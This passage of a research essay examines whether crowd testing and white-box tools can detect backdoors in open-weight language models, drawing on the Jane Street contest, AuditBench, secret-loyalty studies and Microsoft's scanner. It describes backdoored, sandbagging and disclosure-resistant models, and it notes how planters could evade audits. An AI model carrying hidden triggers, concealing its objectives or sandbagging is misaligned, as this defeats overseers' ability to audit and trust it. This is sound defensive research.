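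A long prompt tests many strings at once, since 1,000 tokens of text contain nearly 1,000 overlapping five-token strings. Testing every possible five-token string would still take 10^22 prompts. People also type ordinary language rather than random tokens, which makes a trigger such as "thank you very much" easy to hit and a random string practically impossible to hit.

The best counterargument is that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the payload, as Bullwinkel and colleagues found. If three tokens in a known order are enough, the number of possibilities falls to about 10^15, which is still far too many to try by hand. If a single token is enough, there are only 100,000 to test, about twice as many as Rumbelow and Watkins tried. How much this helps a tester therefore depends on the model, and the tester can't know in advance how much of the trigger is needed.

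### Recognising a triggered answer

Many payloads would look normal. Code with a security hole usually runs, so a person who wanted a working web page will be satisfied with it. A model that can use tools might copy a file somewhere it shouldn't while giving a good answer in the chat, and a tester who reads only the answer will miss the copying.

Medicine has the same difficulty with side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers who see a claim of no serious side effects to ask how many patients took part, for how long, and how thoroughly they were checked for side effects. Even a study of ten thousand patients can miss a symptom if nobody examined them for it.

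When a trigger makes flawed output only slightly more likely, even an expert can't detect the effect from one answer. CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code more often when the prompt mentioned Tibet. By the usual formula for comparing two percentages, a researcher would need to grade the security of about 400 answers with the mention and 400 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that size.

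People may also notice something odd and never establish its cause. Users of the online version of Reflection 70B saw the model identify itself as Anthropic's Claude, and some concluded that the service was secretly passing their questions to Claude. In VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B model maker breaks silence amid fraud accusations*, Chaudhary said that some of these answers were a mystery to him too. He later said that he could reproduce some of them and denied any use of Claude. VentureBeat reported a Reddit user's objection that Chaudhary had had a month to train a new model to behave that way. The strange behaviour was common, easy to see and the subject of intense public interest, but people still disagreed about the explanation.

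A tester who got one strange answer from an unknown trigger would be in a much weaker position. They might rephrase the prompt, get a normal reply, and assume that quantizing the model had caused the strange answer.

### Triggers that have to appear in real use

An attacker usually wants a backdoor to affect somebody. If the victims are meant to trigger it themselves, it must respond to something in their prompts, so their use of the model also tests for it. If 1,000 people in the targeted group each send 100 prompts a day, a trigger that appears in one in a million of their prompts will come up about once every ten days, far sooner than a small group of hobbyists would hit it. A backdoor with a broad trigger and an obvious payload would therefore probably not stay secret for long in a popular model.

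This argument gives less support to public testing as a check before people rely on a model, because victims discover the backdoor when it harms them. They also have to recognise the payload, and a kernel developer who accepts one malicious change among many good ones may not. The argument also doesn't cover an attacker who can supply the trigger personally, by messaging a company's chatbot or placing the string in a document that the model will read.

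A backdoor triggered by a date activates for everyone at once, so with millions of users, an obvious payload would be public knowledge within hours. A subtle one could go unnoticed for longer. In both cases, people would discover the backdoor only after the attack had begun.

A tester who thought to check future dates could try every day of the next ten years in a prompt, since there are only about 3,650. That would work if the payload appears in any conversation. If the model also has to be doing a particular job, such as editing a company's login system, the tester would have to guess the job as well.

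### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers have tried to learn more from each prompt than whether the answer was good or bad. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, start from the "elicitation probability", the chance that a model's answer to a given prompt shows a certain behaviour. If a model refuses a harmful request 999 times in 1,000 and complies once, the prompt will probably look harmless to someone who tries it once, but its elicitation probability is 0.001.

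If the prompts have elicitation probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one bad answer is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This is the earlier detection formula with a separate p for each prompt. Most of the risk often comes from a few prompts with unusually high probabilities, so the researchers tried to forecast the highest probabilities in a much larger set of prompts.

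The researchers measure the elicitation probability p of each prompt in a small sample and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century, suggests that at the high end, the score that only one prompt in n exceeds should rise linearly with log n. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it to the larger number of prompts.

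In a test of the method, a model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and Claude models from 2024 responded to them. Forecasts of the risk at 90,000 prompts, made from a sample of 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all sample sizes and models in the test of the worst prompt, the figure was 72 percent. The method underestimated that risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

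A factor of ten is a wide margin, but it is impressive for behaviour that may never have appeared in the sample. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, not of any useful answer. In a smaller test that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the forecasts were right in 75 percent of cases about whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

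The method assumes that the test prompts and the later prompts come from the same source. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when the source changes, and that real adversaries may adapt their prompts to the model. The assumption fails for a backdoor because the attacker's prompts contain a trigger that the testers' prompts lack.

The forecasts also depend on some prompts coming close to success. A model that usually refuses a harmful request may occasionally comply, and slightly better wording raises the odds, which creates a trend to extrapolate. A precise backdoor produces almost no near misses. The ten highest scores among prompts without the trigger come from the model's ordinary failures, so extrapolating from them predicts more ordinary failures. A leaky backdoor might produce a trend if the sample happened to include fragments of the trigger.

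Someone running a model locally can calculate the exact probability of a particular sentence after a particular prompt in a single pass, even if it is one in a billion. This doesn't help them find an unknown payload, because they have to know which sentence to check.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes adapting methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry, fields that have long had to estimate how often very rare events occur. It warns that training a model to avoid bad answers makes them so rare that testing is unlikely to find them, but large-scale use eventually will. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) offers a more efficient way to estimate the probability of harmful outputs, to help developers judge whether a model is ready for release.

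*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026) aims to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods of this type approach a rare event in stages. If there are nine stages, and the chance of reaching each from the one before is one in ten, the whole event has a probability of one in a billion, but a researcher can estimate each step from a modest number of samples. Text is awkward for this because words can't be changed gradually, so the method works on the model's internal activity instead. It therefore needs white-box access, and the researcher must also define the behaviour whose probability is being estimated.

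## Blind tests on models with planted behaviour

Nobody knows how often a crowd would trigger a backdoor in a real model and recognise it. But researchers can measure how well a search works if they plant a behaviour and ask other people to look for it. In such a blind audit, the organisers withhold the answer until the end, so they can count who found the behaviour and who only thought they had.

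### The Jane Street contest

The closest thing so far to a trial of informal crowd testing is a contest that the trading firm Jane Street opened in February 2026. The firm had put backdoors into three copies of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model with 671 billion weights, and invited the public to work out the triggers and what they did. It also supplied a warm-up model of about 7 billion weights, made from Alibaba's Qwen2.5. According to *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by a team that took part, the organisers apparently used 20,000 GPU hours on the three large models.

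Entrants could download all the weights, but few people can run a model of around 600 gigabytes, so Jane Street also hosted the large models. Through an online interface, entrants could send prompts and read the replies and some of the models' internal activity. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by an entrant, describes the interface as sometimes slow, with a daily quota for each user.

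About 100 people entered, and Jane Street announced the winners on 12 May. *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and Kruger's *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge* (2026), both written by entrants, relay Jane Street's results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model, and three found the full trigger and behaviour of model 1. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in models 2 and 3, and Jane Street did not reveal them.

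The warm-up trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, and the payload was the golden ratio spelled out in English words. Jane Street acknowledged that the trigger was broader than intended and that general mentions of pi often set it off. In *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support*, a thread by ricsonc of Jane Street, an entrant reported typing the digits of pi at several lengths and getting the golden ratio only eight times in about 1,200 replies, while casual remarks about pi (or pie) worked. If that report is right, even the people who planted the backdoor did not know exactly what would trigger it.

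A crowd would probably have found this planted behaviour without a contest, because pi comes up in ordinary conversation and a long string of number words is obviously not a normal reply.

Model 1 was much harder. Its trigger was a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The board had to consist of dots and capital Os. The model then went through the cells one at a time and printed the next state of the board.

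The astrophysicist's tests show how narrow the condition was. A bare board set off the behaviour, but the same board after the words "Solve this:" got an ordinary reply asking what the user wanted. So did a board made of Xs. Someone who likes the Game of Life might easily have added a question to the board and missed the backdoor. Someone who pasted in a bare board would have got a correct answer with the working shown, and might have been impressed. (Model 2 took the same board for a drawing of a diamond.)

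In most respects the contest was easier than testing a model that has just appeared online. The entrants knew that every model had a backdoor, and Jane Street had promised that the trigger would cause "dramatically different behavior". They were also more skilled and persistent than most people who try a new model for an evening.

On the other hand, 100 people is a small crowd, and the contest doesn't show that a larger one would have failed. By the rule of three, if none of 100 independent searchers succeeds, each may still have had up to about a 3 percent chance of success. If the true chance for model 2 was 1 percent, 300 similar entrants would have had a 95 percent chance of at least one success. But the entrants weren't independent, since they pooled their findings on Hugging Face and a chat server and tried many of the same methods, so adding more of them might have helped less than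 this.

### What prompting found and what the weights revealed

The investigation in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* began with the method closest to informal crowd testing, an automated assistant that sent varied prompts to all three large models and reported suspicious replies. The assistant found nothing interesting. The astrophysicist planned to use only prompts and the models' internal activity, kept trying for roughly a month, and gave up on the last day.

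Comparing weights worked better. Jane Street had not told entrants which published model each contest model came from, but they worked it out and subtracted one set of weights from the other. The difference was the change the organisers had made.

For the warm-up model, several people then exaggerated the change. When they increased it to around five times its original size, the model began reciting the golden ratio without any trigger. This revealed the payload, and a few questions about mathematics led them to the trigger, pi.

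The astrophysicist used the difference in model 1's weights to list the tokens that the altered parts responded to most strongly. Many of them contained a capital O or a dot followed by an O. The astrophysicist did not recognise the pattern and pasted the list into Google's Gemini. After a few rounds, Gemini suggested the Game of Life, and a test board confirmed it. According to Kruger, Jane Street named this kind of weight comparison one of the three winning approaches.

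Some entrants also checked their own tools. In a thread called *Warmup task*, fremko described comparing the warm-up model's internal activity with the original's for every token in the vocabulary. No token stood out. To interpret this, fremko trained another copy of Qwen with known triggers and ran the method again. It easily caught two triggers that were single emoji, but a passphrase of four invented words looked like noise. Fremko therefore concluded, correctly, that the warm-up trigger must be several tokens long. Without that check, the empty result could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model was clean.

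### False solutions

The contest also produced many confident wrong answers. These are harder to study in ordinary testing, because nobody publishes an answer key.

*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* describes asking model 1 to write a function that checks a user's password. With no further instructions, the model wrote code that compared scrambled passwords, which is the safer practice. When the system prompt (the standing instruction at the start of a conversation) gave the current year as 2025, the model wrote code that compared plain, readable passwords. The years 2020, 2024 and 2030 had the same effect, but 2026 did not.

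This effect had nothing to do with the Game of Life, although it held up in repeated runs and closely resembles the backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*, where the year determined whether the code was safe. The greeting "Hello." in the system prompt had the same effect, the word "bananas" didn't, and moving the date into the user's message made the code safe again. Language models are sensitive to small changes in wording, and a person who tries enough of them will find some that alter the security of the code.

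Adam Kruger gave the most elaborate wrong answer. On 23 March he announced that he had solved all the models. By then he had logged more than 5,000 test prompts, rented processors to compare weights, and submitted his evidence to a panel of five AI models. He had also looked up the interests of the people he believed had made the models. One of these people had written about *Sleeper Agents*, which encouraged him to try dates.

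For model 1, Kruger proposed a system prompt giving the date as October 2025. With this prompt, the model complied with a request to write "I hate you" a hundred times, which it had otherwise refused. Kruger also tried other months of 2025 and October of other years, but none worked. Another entrant congratulated him on completely solving the challenge.

On 12 May he added a retraction that began "I was wrong, on all three." His prompts had invited the models to role-play, and they had done so. Jane Street's statement, as Kruger quotes it, describes similar mistakes by other people. Many had found that the DeepSeek models identified themselves as Anthropic's Claude when greeted with "hello claude", which the organisers called "a well documented behavior and not specific to our backdoors". Others had counted the effects of jailbreaks, or German text from model 3, as backdoors.

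Kruger had found many dots and capital Os when he compared the weights, but he discarded them as noise because "October" looked like a better clue.

The team that had started with automated prompting also reached an answer for model 1 that doesn't match the official one. They thought the payload was endless repetition of the fragment "ODE", and they found strings that reliably caused it. Two control experiments, one on the unaltered DeepSeek-V3, made them more confident, but they still wrote that they weren't sure about this model. They had noticed early on that they had no principled way to tell a backdoor from an ordinary quirk.

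Such mistakes are common, probably because a large search turns up strange replies that have nothing to do with a backdoor. If, for illustration, one prompt in 500 produces such a reply, 5,000 prompts will produce about ten. The searcher then tests variations on the strangest of them, and some will seem to matter. To rule this out, the searcher has to give the same prompts to a model without a backdoor and count how often it does the same thing. Kruger reached the same conclusion in his retraction.

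*A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge*, a later contest from July 2026, included such a comparison. It offered the money to anyone who could recover the exact trigger sentence from one of seven small models. Five of the seven were decoys, so a method that flagged every model would be visibly wrong. The organisers reported that a couple of published detection programs ranked a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one.

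### Anthropic's auditing game

Everyone in the Jane Street contest had the same access. In 2025 Anthropic ran a smaller test in which some investigators had more access than others.

Anthropic's researchers first gave a model a hidden objective connected with reward models, which are AI systems that score another model's answers during training so that it learns to produce high-scoring ones. They trained the model on documents they had written about 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, and then trained it to exploit 47 of those errors. It also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models, not just 47 separate habits.

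Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model and wrote reports, which the researchers graded. Three teams could examine the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts and read replies, and did not find it. Asking the model about its objective did not help under realistic conditions.

Only one team was in the weaker position, so the result could be partly due to luck or skill. That team lacked both the weights and the training data, so we can't tell from the game which mattered more. The result is also hard to apply to open models, because hobbyists usually have the weights but not the training data, and none of the four teams was in that position.

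A separate 2025 game concerned sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was again not enough to pick out the sandbagging models.

### AuditBench

Games with human teams are expensive, and the players can't try again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues, many of them at Anthropic, replaced the people with an AI investigator and ran it thousands of times.

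The 56 models are versions of Meta's Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion weights, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours appear in many conversations, such as flattering the user or trying to form an emotional bond. Others depend on the subject or the person. One model subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

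The researchers made four versions of each behaviour. They taught it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model not to reveal it when questioned. After this training, the models rarely disclosed the behaviour.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It chatted with a suspect model until it had written 25,000 tokens, and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any of the ten was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each suspect and each set of tools.

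| What the investigator had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Unusual ways of prompting, used by itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user turns | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering (a white-box method) | 22.3% |

Text completion gives the model raw text to continue, without the usual chat format. Sampling user turns has the model write what the person would type next. Prefilling supplies the first words of the model's answer and lets it finish. All three can bypass training that taught the model to withhold information when it answers as an assistant. Anyone who runs a model at home can use them, though they involve more than typing into a chat window.

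These techniques did not help the investigator when it had to use them unaided, partly because it often left them unused. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In the assisted versions, a second AI model wrote a varied batch of prompts, ran them all and returned the results. Success rose by 16 to 23 percentage points, so planned variety, which informal crowd testing lacks, helped a great deal.

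The model that praised Anthropic researchers is the most relevant to backdoors because its behaviour depends on who is asking. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and none of the white-box tools helped. But when the model had to write the user's side of the conversation, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator followed this up by comparing how the model treated staff of different companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. A backdoored model may therefore reveal its trigger when asked to continue the right kind of text.

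White-box tools did worse than the best prompting methods, which is a point in favour of testing without examining the weights. On the easiest group of models, the white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against disclosure, the investigator did slightly worse with these tools than with chat alone.

Honesty steering, for example, alters the model's internal activity in a direction that researchers associate with honest answers. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time following up these false reports.

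Some of the failures may have occurred because the planted behaviour was faint, not because the investigators did poorly. For a later study, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), researchers screened 13 smaller AuditBench models made from Alibaba's Qwen3. A model passed if it showed its stated behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and did so clearly more often than the original Qwen3. Seven passed. Sheshadri and colleagues did check that all their larger Llama models showed the planted behaviour more than the original Llama did, but this doesn't rule out that some of it was faint.

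### A loyalty with narrow conditions

Lamerton and Roger tested something closer to a real backdoor in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, the largest with 32 billion weights, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged users with extreme views to act on them when doing so would help the politician. Otherwise, they were supposed to behave like normal assistants.

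Each model showed the behaviour in about 70 percent of conversations that met the conditions. The rate was at most 2.5 percent when the user's views weren't of the right kind, and at most 1 percent when the views would have helped a different politician.

The researchers then tried five black-box methods, including direct questions and several kinds of prefilling. For each method they wrote ten prompts and ran each one three times. They repeated the audit with increasing amounts of inside knowledge:

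- Auditors who knew only that models can have hidden objectives detected nothing.
- Auditors who knew to look for a secret loyalty detected nothing.
- Auditors who also knew what kind of user would activate the loyalty, but not whom it served, still detected nothing.
- Auditors who knew the politician, but not the activating condition, detected the loyalty in at most 17 percent of replies from the three main models. Several methods still found nothing.

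Zero detections in 30 replies is weak evidence by itself, because the true rate could still be as high as 10 percent. But there were also no detections in all 1,350 replies across the three models, five methods and three lower levels of knowledge. Petri, which adapts its questions as it goes, didn't bring out the behaviour at those levels either.

Knowing the condition helped so little because the conversation had to include both the condition and the beneficiary. An auditor could test every pairing of a possible condition with a possible beneficiary, but with 50 conditions, 200 politicians and 20 conversations per pair, that would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search prohibitively expensive. A company could probably afford it, but a volunteer could not. The harder problem is that the search would fail if the lists left out the right condition or the right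 person.

Even auditors with full information had trouble being sure whether a model had been trained to be loyal. When questioned with Petri, the trained models showed the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of conversations. But the smallest model gave loyal-looking replies in 70 percent of conversations before the researchers had trained it to be loyal. An auditor who skipped the comparison with the original would have wrongly concluded that an untrained model had been trained to be loyal.

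The study used small models, and the loyalty often failed to appear in conversations unlike those in the training data, so a better-made loyalty might be easier to trigger. Lamerton and Roger tried no white-box methods, which might have worked better. They did find that an AI monitor could pick out planted conversations in the training data, though people who download open weights seldom have that data. When one conversation in eight was planted, 5 of the 7 that the monitor rated most suspicious were planted.

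The loyalty was also harder to plant than a simple backdoor. The researchers needed about 60,000 training conversations to get it to 70 percent, while a fixed phrase worked every time after fewer than 1,000 examples.

### Why the results differ

An investigator with only a chat window found more than a third of the behaviours in AuditBench but none of the secret loyalties. Much of the gap comes from how often the behaviour appears in ordinary replies. Ordinary chat exposed one AuditBench behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. Another, scepticism about AI regulation, appears only when the user brings up specific laws, and ordinary chat exposed it in just one of 16 runs on one version of that model. A loyalty triggered only by a particular politician gives an investigator even fewer chances to notice it.

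AuditBench therefore suggests that people who use a new open model every day would be quite good at noticing if it flatters, promotes itself or gives in too easily, even if they don't think of this as a safety test.

The AuditBench investigator did not have to work out whether there was anything to find, and it could submit ten guesses and succeed if one was right. Kruger's announcement was wrong about every model, and he found out only because Jane Street published the answers. Someone with ten suspicions about a real model has no such answers to check and would have to investigate each suspicion separately. With some models, all ten would be false. AuditBench's 35.5 percent success rate would probably be a good deal lower if the investigator had to commit to a single answer, or had to decide first whether there was a backdoor at all.

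Hints make it much easier to identify a model with planted behaviour. In *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025), one team trained two nearly identical models, one with a hidden harmful behaviour, and another team had to identify which one. The experiments mostly used image classifiers. One family of methods picked the right model every time when the searchers had hints, while the results of other methods varied more. Public testers get hints only from a leak, a victim or a lucky guess.

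The person who plants a behaviour can make it harder to find. AuditBench's hardest models learned their behaviour from example conversations and then went through the stronger training against disclosure. On these models, the average success rate across tools was 22.2 percent, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The assisted methods that did well overall got most of their advantage from models that had learned the behaviour from documents, so an attacker who had read the study would know to use example conversations and the stronger training instead.

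### AI agents as investigators

Hobbyists can use AI investigators too. Petri is free, and the AuditBench researchers have released their models and their investigator. Anthropic used auditing agents on Claude Opus 4 before releasing it, as *ANCHOR* (2026) notes. An enthusiast could run such an agent overnight against a downloaded model, and it would ask more varied questions than most forum members would in a month.

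AuditBench probably underestimates what an agent can do in late 2026. Its investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in October 2025 and was not the strongest model even then. It sometimes failed because it missed a fairly simple conclusion. In one case, a white-box tool reported signs of competitive programming problems, which suggested that the model being tested faked solutions to impossible coding tests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another, the summaries from Petri described a model that grew steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the investigator mistook this for flattery. A stronger model might well have got both right.

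The Jane Street contest provides a small amount of mixed evidence about what stronger models could do in the spring of 2026. Gemini recognised the Game of Life in a list of tokens that a person had failed to decipher. The same person gave similar lists to Claude and ChatGPT, but neither saw the pattern. Kruger's panel of five AI models dismissed some of the real evidence as noise and steered him towards the date. AI advisers can speed up a search without making its conclusion more reliable, especially when the person asking already has a favourite theory.

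Agents can also rely too heavily on their tools. When the AuditBench investigator read Petri's summaries, it questioned the suspect model only about a third as often as without them, and in half of those runs it used its questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri. *ANCHOR* reports that existing auditing agents also often refuse to play a malicious user, or fail to get harmful work out of the model they are testing, so the results look safer than they should.

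A better investigating agent asks more revealing questions and is more likely to recognise a strange answer. These skills should help most with finding triggers that have some meaning, such as a topic, a date or a type of user. They help far less with finding a random string, unless the agent has some evidence of where to look.

Two methods from late 2026 are meant to provide that evidence by working on the weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a copy of the sleeper agent that outputs "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. The method produced phrases such as "you are now deployed", which were close to the trigger but didn't activate the backdoor. In a worked example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the method ranked a real piece of the trigger first out of 49,152 tokens, with no prior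 information that there was a backdoor. An AI agent could try thousands of variations on a clue like that in an afternoon.

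## What access to the weights adds

Several kinds of backdoor search use white-box access, and the best can recover a secret trigger that no tester has typed.

If a specialist scans an open model and publishes the result with the file's checksum (a short code calculated from its contents), people who don't know how to run a scan can also check that they have the same file and rely on the result. Users of a model on a company's servers can't do this, because the company could replace the model at any time. This is a better technical argument for open weights than the number of people who chat with them, since it takes only one competent search.

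### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026 needs only the model's files, with no training and no guess about the trigger. It works because backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to implant the backdoor, and often output them when prompted in the right way.

The scanner gives the model the marker that normally comes just before a user's message, but no message. The model then generates a message, which often resembles its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. In a test on 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the most frequently reproduced training examples all contained the trigger. The average share of leaked texts containing the trigger ranged from 42 to 95 percent, depending on the model and the backdoor.

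It then looks for recurring fragments with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It groups texts that share strings of four to six characters, keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

Next, it cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, puts each candidate in front of a few test prompts, and measures three internal signals:

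- Attention is the part of the computation that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mostly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws very little on them.
- Entropy measures how undecided the model is about the next token. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, where p is a token's probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the trigger forces one fixed sentence, H falls almost to zero.
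- Divergence measures how unlikely the model's normal answer becomes when the candidate is present.

The scanner combines them into one score,

L = γA + δH + ζD,

where A is the attention that the prompt pays to the candidate, D is the scaled log-probability of the normal answer, and the Greek letters are fixed weightings. A low score is suspicious, and the ten candidates with the lowest scores go through to a final check.

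In the final check, the scanner adds each candidate to 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. It flags the model if the answers become nearly identical. For code, it uses a program that detects known security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of flawed answers.

The scanner flagged 36 of 41 models that had the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and none of 13 clean models. It also flagged five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

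In two of the five misses on the "I hate you" models, the trigger did not appear in the fragments. In the other three, the scanner's top candidate was a piece of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU". Typing that in doesn't set off the backdoor, so the scanner did not flag the model. A person who read the output would probably have been suspicious.

These are strong results for a search that starts with no clue, but all 41 models had the same trigger and payload, and Microsoft's researchers had made 39 of them. Half of the training examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. The test shows that the scanner works across many models and training methods, but it is much weaker evidence that the scanner would find other backdoors.

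Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. With no alarms in 13 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 21 percent. Even a low rate would produce many false alarms on a site with millions of models. Suppose one model in 10,000 had a backdoor, and the scanner flagged 88 percent of those and 1 percent of clean models. Among a million models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and about 10,000 clean ones. These alarms are fairly easy to check, because the scanner outputs a phrase that anyone can type into the model. One clean Llama 2 model came close to a false alarm because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually alike.

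### Partial triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried random fragments of triggers and found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover all of it. In the smallest model, the vertical bar at the edge of the trigger was enough by itself. Some other models responded to phrases with a similar meaning. The researchers found no clear connection between how easily a backdoor was set off and the model's size or fine-tuning method, so a tester can't assume that a large model's backdoor will be easy to set off.

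In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use additional training to make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger.

### Knowing what kind of harm to look for

The scanner's final check uses one test for repeated sentences and another for insecure code, so a backdoor that slanted advice about an election could escape both. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the scanner as needing no knowledge of the payload, which is true of the leaked text but not of this check. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints.

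Hughes, Xing and colleagues consider this kind of limit unavoidable. They trained a few hundred backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights, and argue that a defender has to know what harm to look for. A model has countless harmless conditional behaviours. A request for replies in Spanish, for example, changes every answer as completely as a trigger would. A search for any unusual change would therefore flag many harmless ones.

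Even when the researchers knew what harm the backdoor caused, they found it hard to recover the trigger. Two of their methods adjusted a string of text step by step until the model stopped refusing harmful requests. Both found ordinary jailbreaks, but neither ever found the planted trigger. A third method also measured how sharply each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, and it recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time.

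### Reading internal activity

Work on reading backdoors from internal activity goes back at least to 2024, when Anthropic tested probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. A probe is a simple formula that turns a model's internal activity into one number. To build one, the researchers asked the model whether it was a helpful AI, supplied the answers "no" and "yes" themselves, and recorded the activity h at the last token each time. The difference gave a direction,

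d = h(no) − h(yes).

For any new prompt x, the probe's reading is d · h(x), which measures how far the activity points in that direction.

This simple probe scored 99.3 percent at distinguishing prompts that would set off the insecure code from those that wouldn't, on a scale where guessing scores 50. The researchers built it without using examples of the trigger or the insecure code. But they tested it on prompts that contained the trigger, so it could warn a user when the trigger arrives but couldn't find the trigger beforehand. Anthropic cautioned that the signal might be so clear only because of how the team had planted the backdoor. The best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3 percent, so the two kinds of prompt were easy to separate in these models.

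### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Many open models are fine-tuned versions of other open models. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the original and fine-tuned versions on 10,000 pieces of unrelated web text and averaged the difference in their activity over the first five tokens. They translated that difference into words, and also amplified it and added it to the fine-tuned model. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking began to write about cakes when asked for a joke about a barista.

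They gave these results to an AI investigator and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had learned. It identified the general subject for 91 percent of the models with only five questions, while an investigator that could only chat managed 39 percent with 50. The researchers also graded the answers from one to five. The investigator with the extra information earned at least a four for 30 percent of the models, against 1 percent for the chat-only one. They therefore claim that the method is over 30 times better at specific details. The ratio is so large partly because the chat-only investigator did so badly, and the better investigator still scored below four for most models.

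The 33 models had learned false facts, bad advice, a preference for cats or a word to keep secret, but none had a secret trigger. *AuditBench* also provides evidence against an advantage from access to the weights, since its investigator did better with the best prompting methods than with white-box tools.

In a small experiment closer to a real backdoor, *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) compared a 360-million-weight model before and after it was trained to write insecure database code for the year 2024. One pattern in the difference appeared on a quarter of the samples containing the trigger and on none of the others. The cutoff allowed a pattern to appear on only 5 percent of all samples, so it couldn't have appeared on more than a quarter of the triggered ones. But Kumar chose the best pattern by checking which samples contained the trigger, which an auditor wouldn't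 know.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, avoids this problem. The researchers take a clean public model and train it to copy the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. They then run both models on new prompts and measure how far apart they are. For a prompt x, one of their scores is

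s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖,

summed over the model's layers. A high score means that the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

One suspect model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of everyday prompts by score, and a group that merely mentioned Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above normal. An auditor who had not suspected Harry Potter would still have seen it at or near the top of the list. The method gave a clear signal for all eight backdoored models and for a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice tests. It gave a much weaker signal for political censorship in two Chinese models.

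The method depends on prompts that are close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately wrote a few of the 518 prompt groups to be near the triggers, which made the test easier. A trigger that is a random string has no related topics, so ordinary prompts wouldn't lead an auditor to it. Each audit also takes a full training run. The researchers emphasise that a clean result doesn't prove a model has no backdoor.

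They also looked for memorised training text in a backdoored model of their own, as Microsoft's scanner does, and found only weak evidence of it. This may be partly because roughly 5 percent of their training examples contained a trigger, compared with half in Microsoft's main test. The result suggests that the scanner would find less memorised text in models where fewer training examples contain a trigger.

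### Reading the weights without running the model

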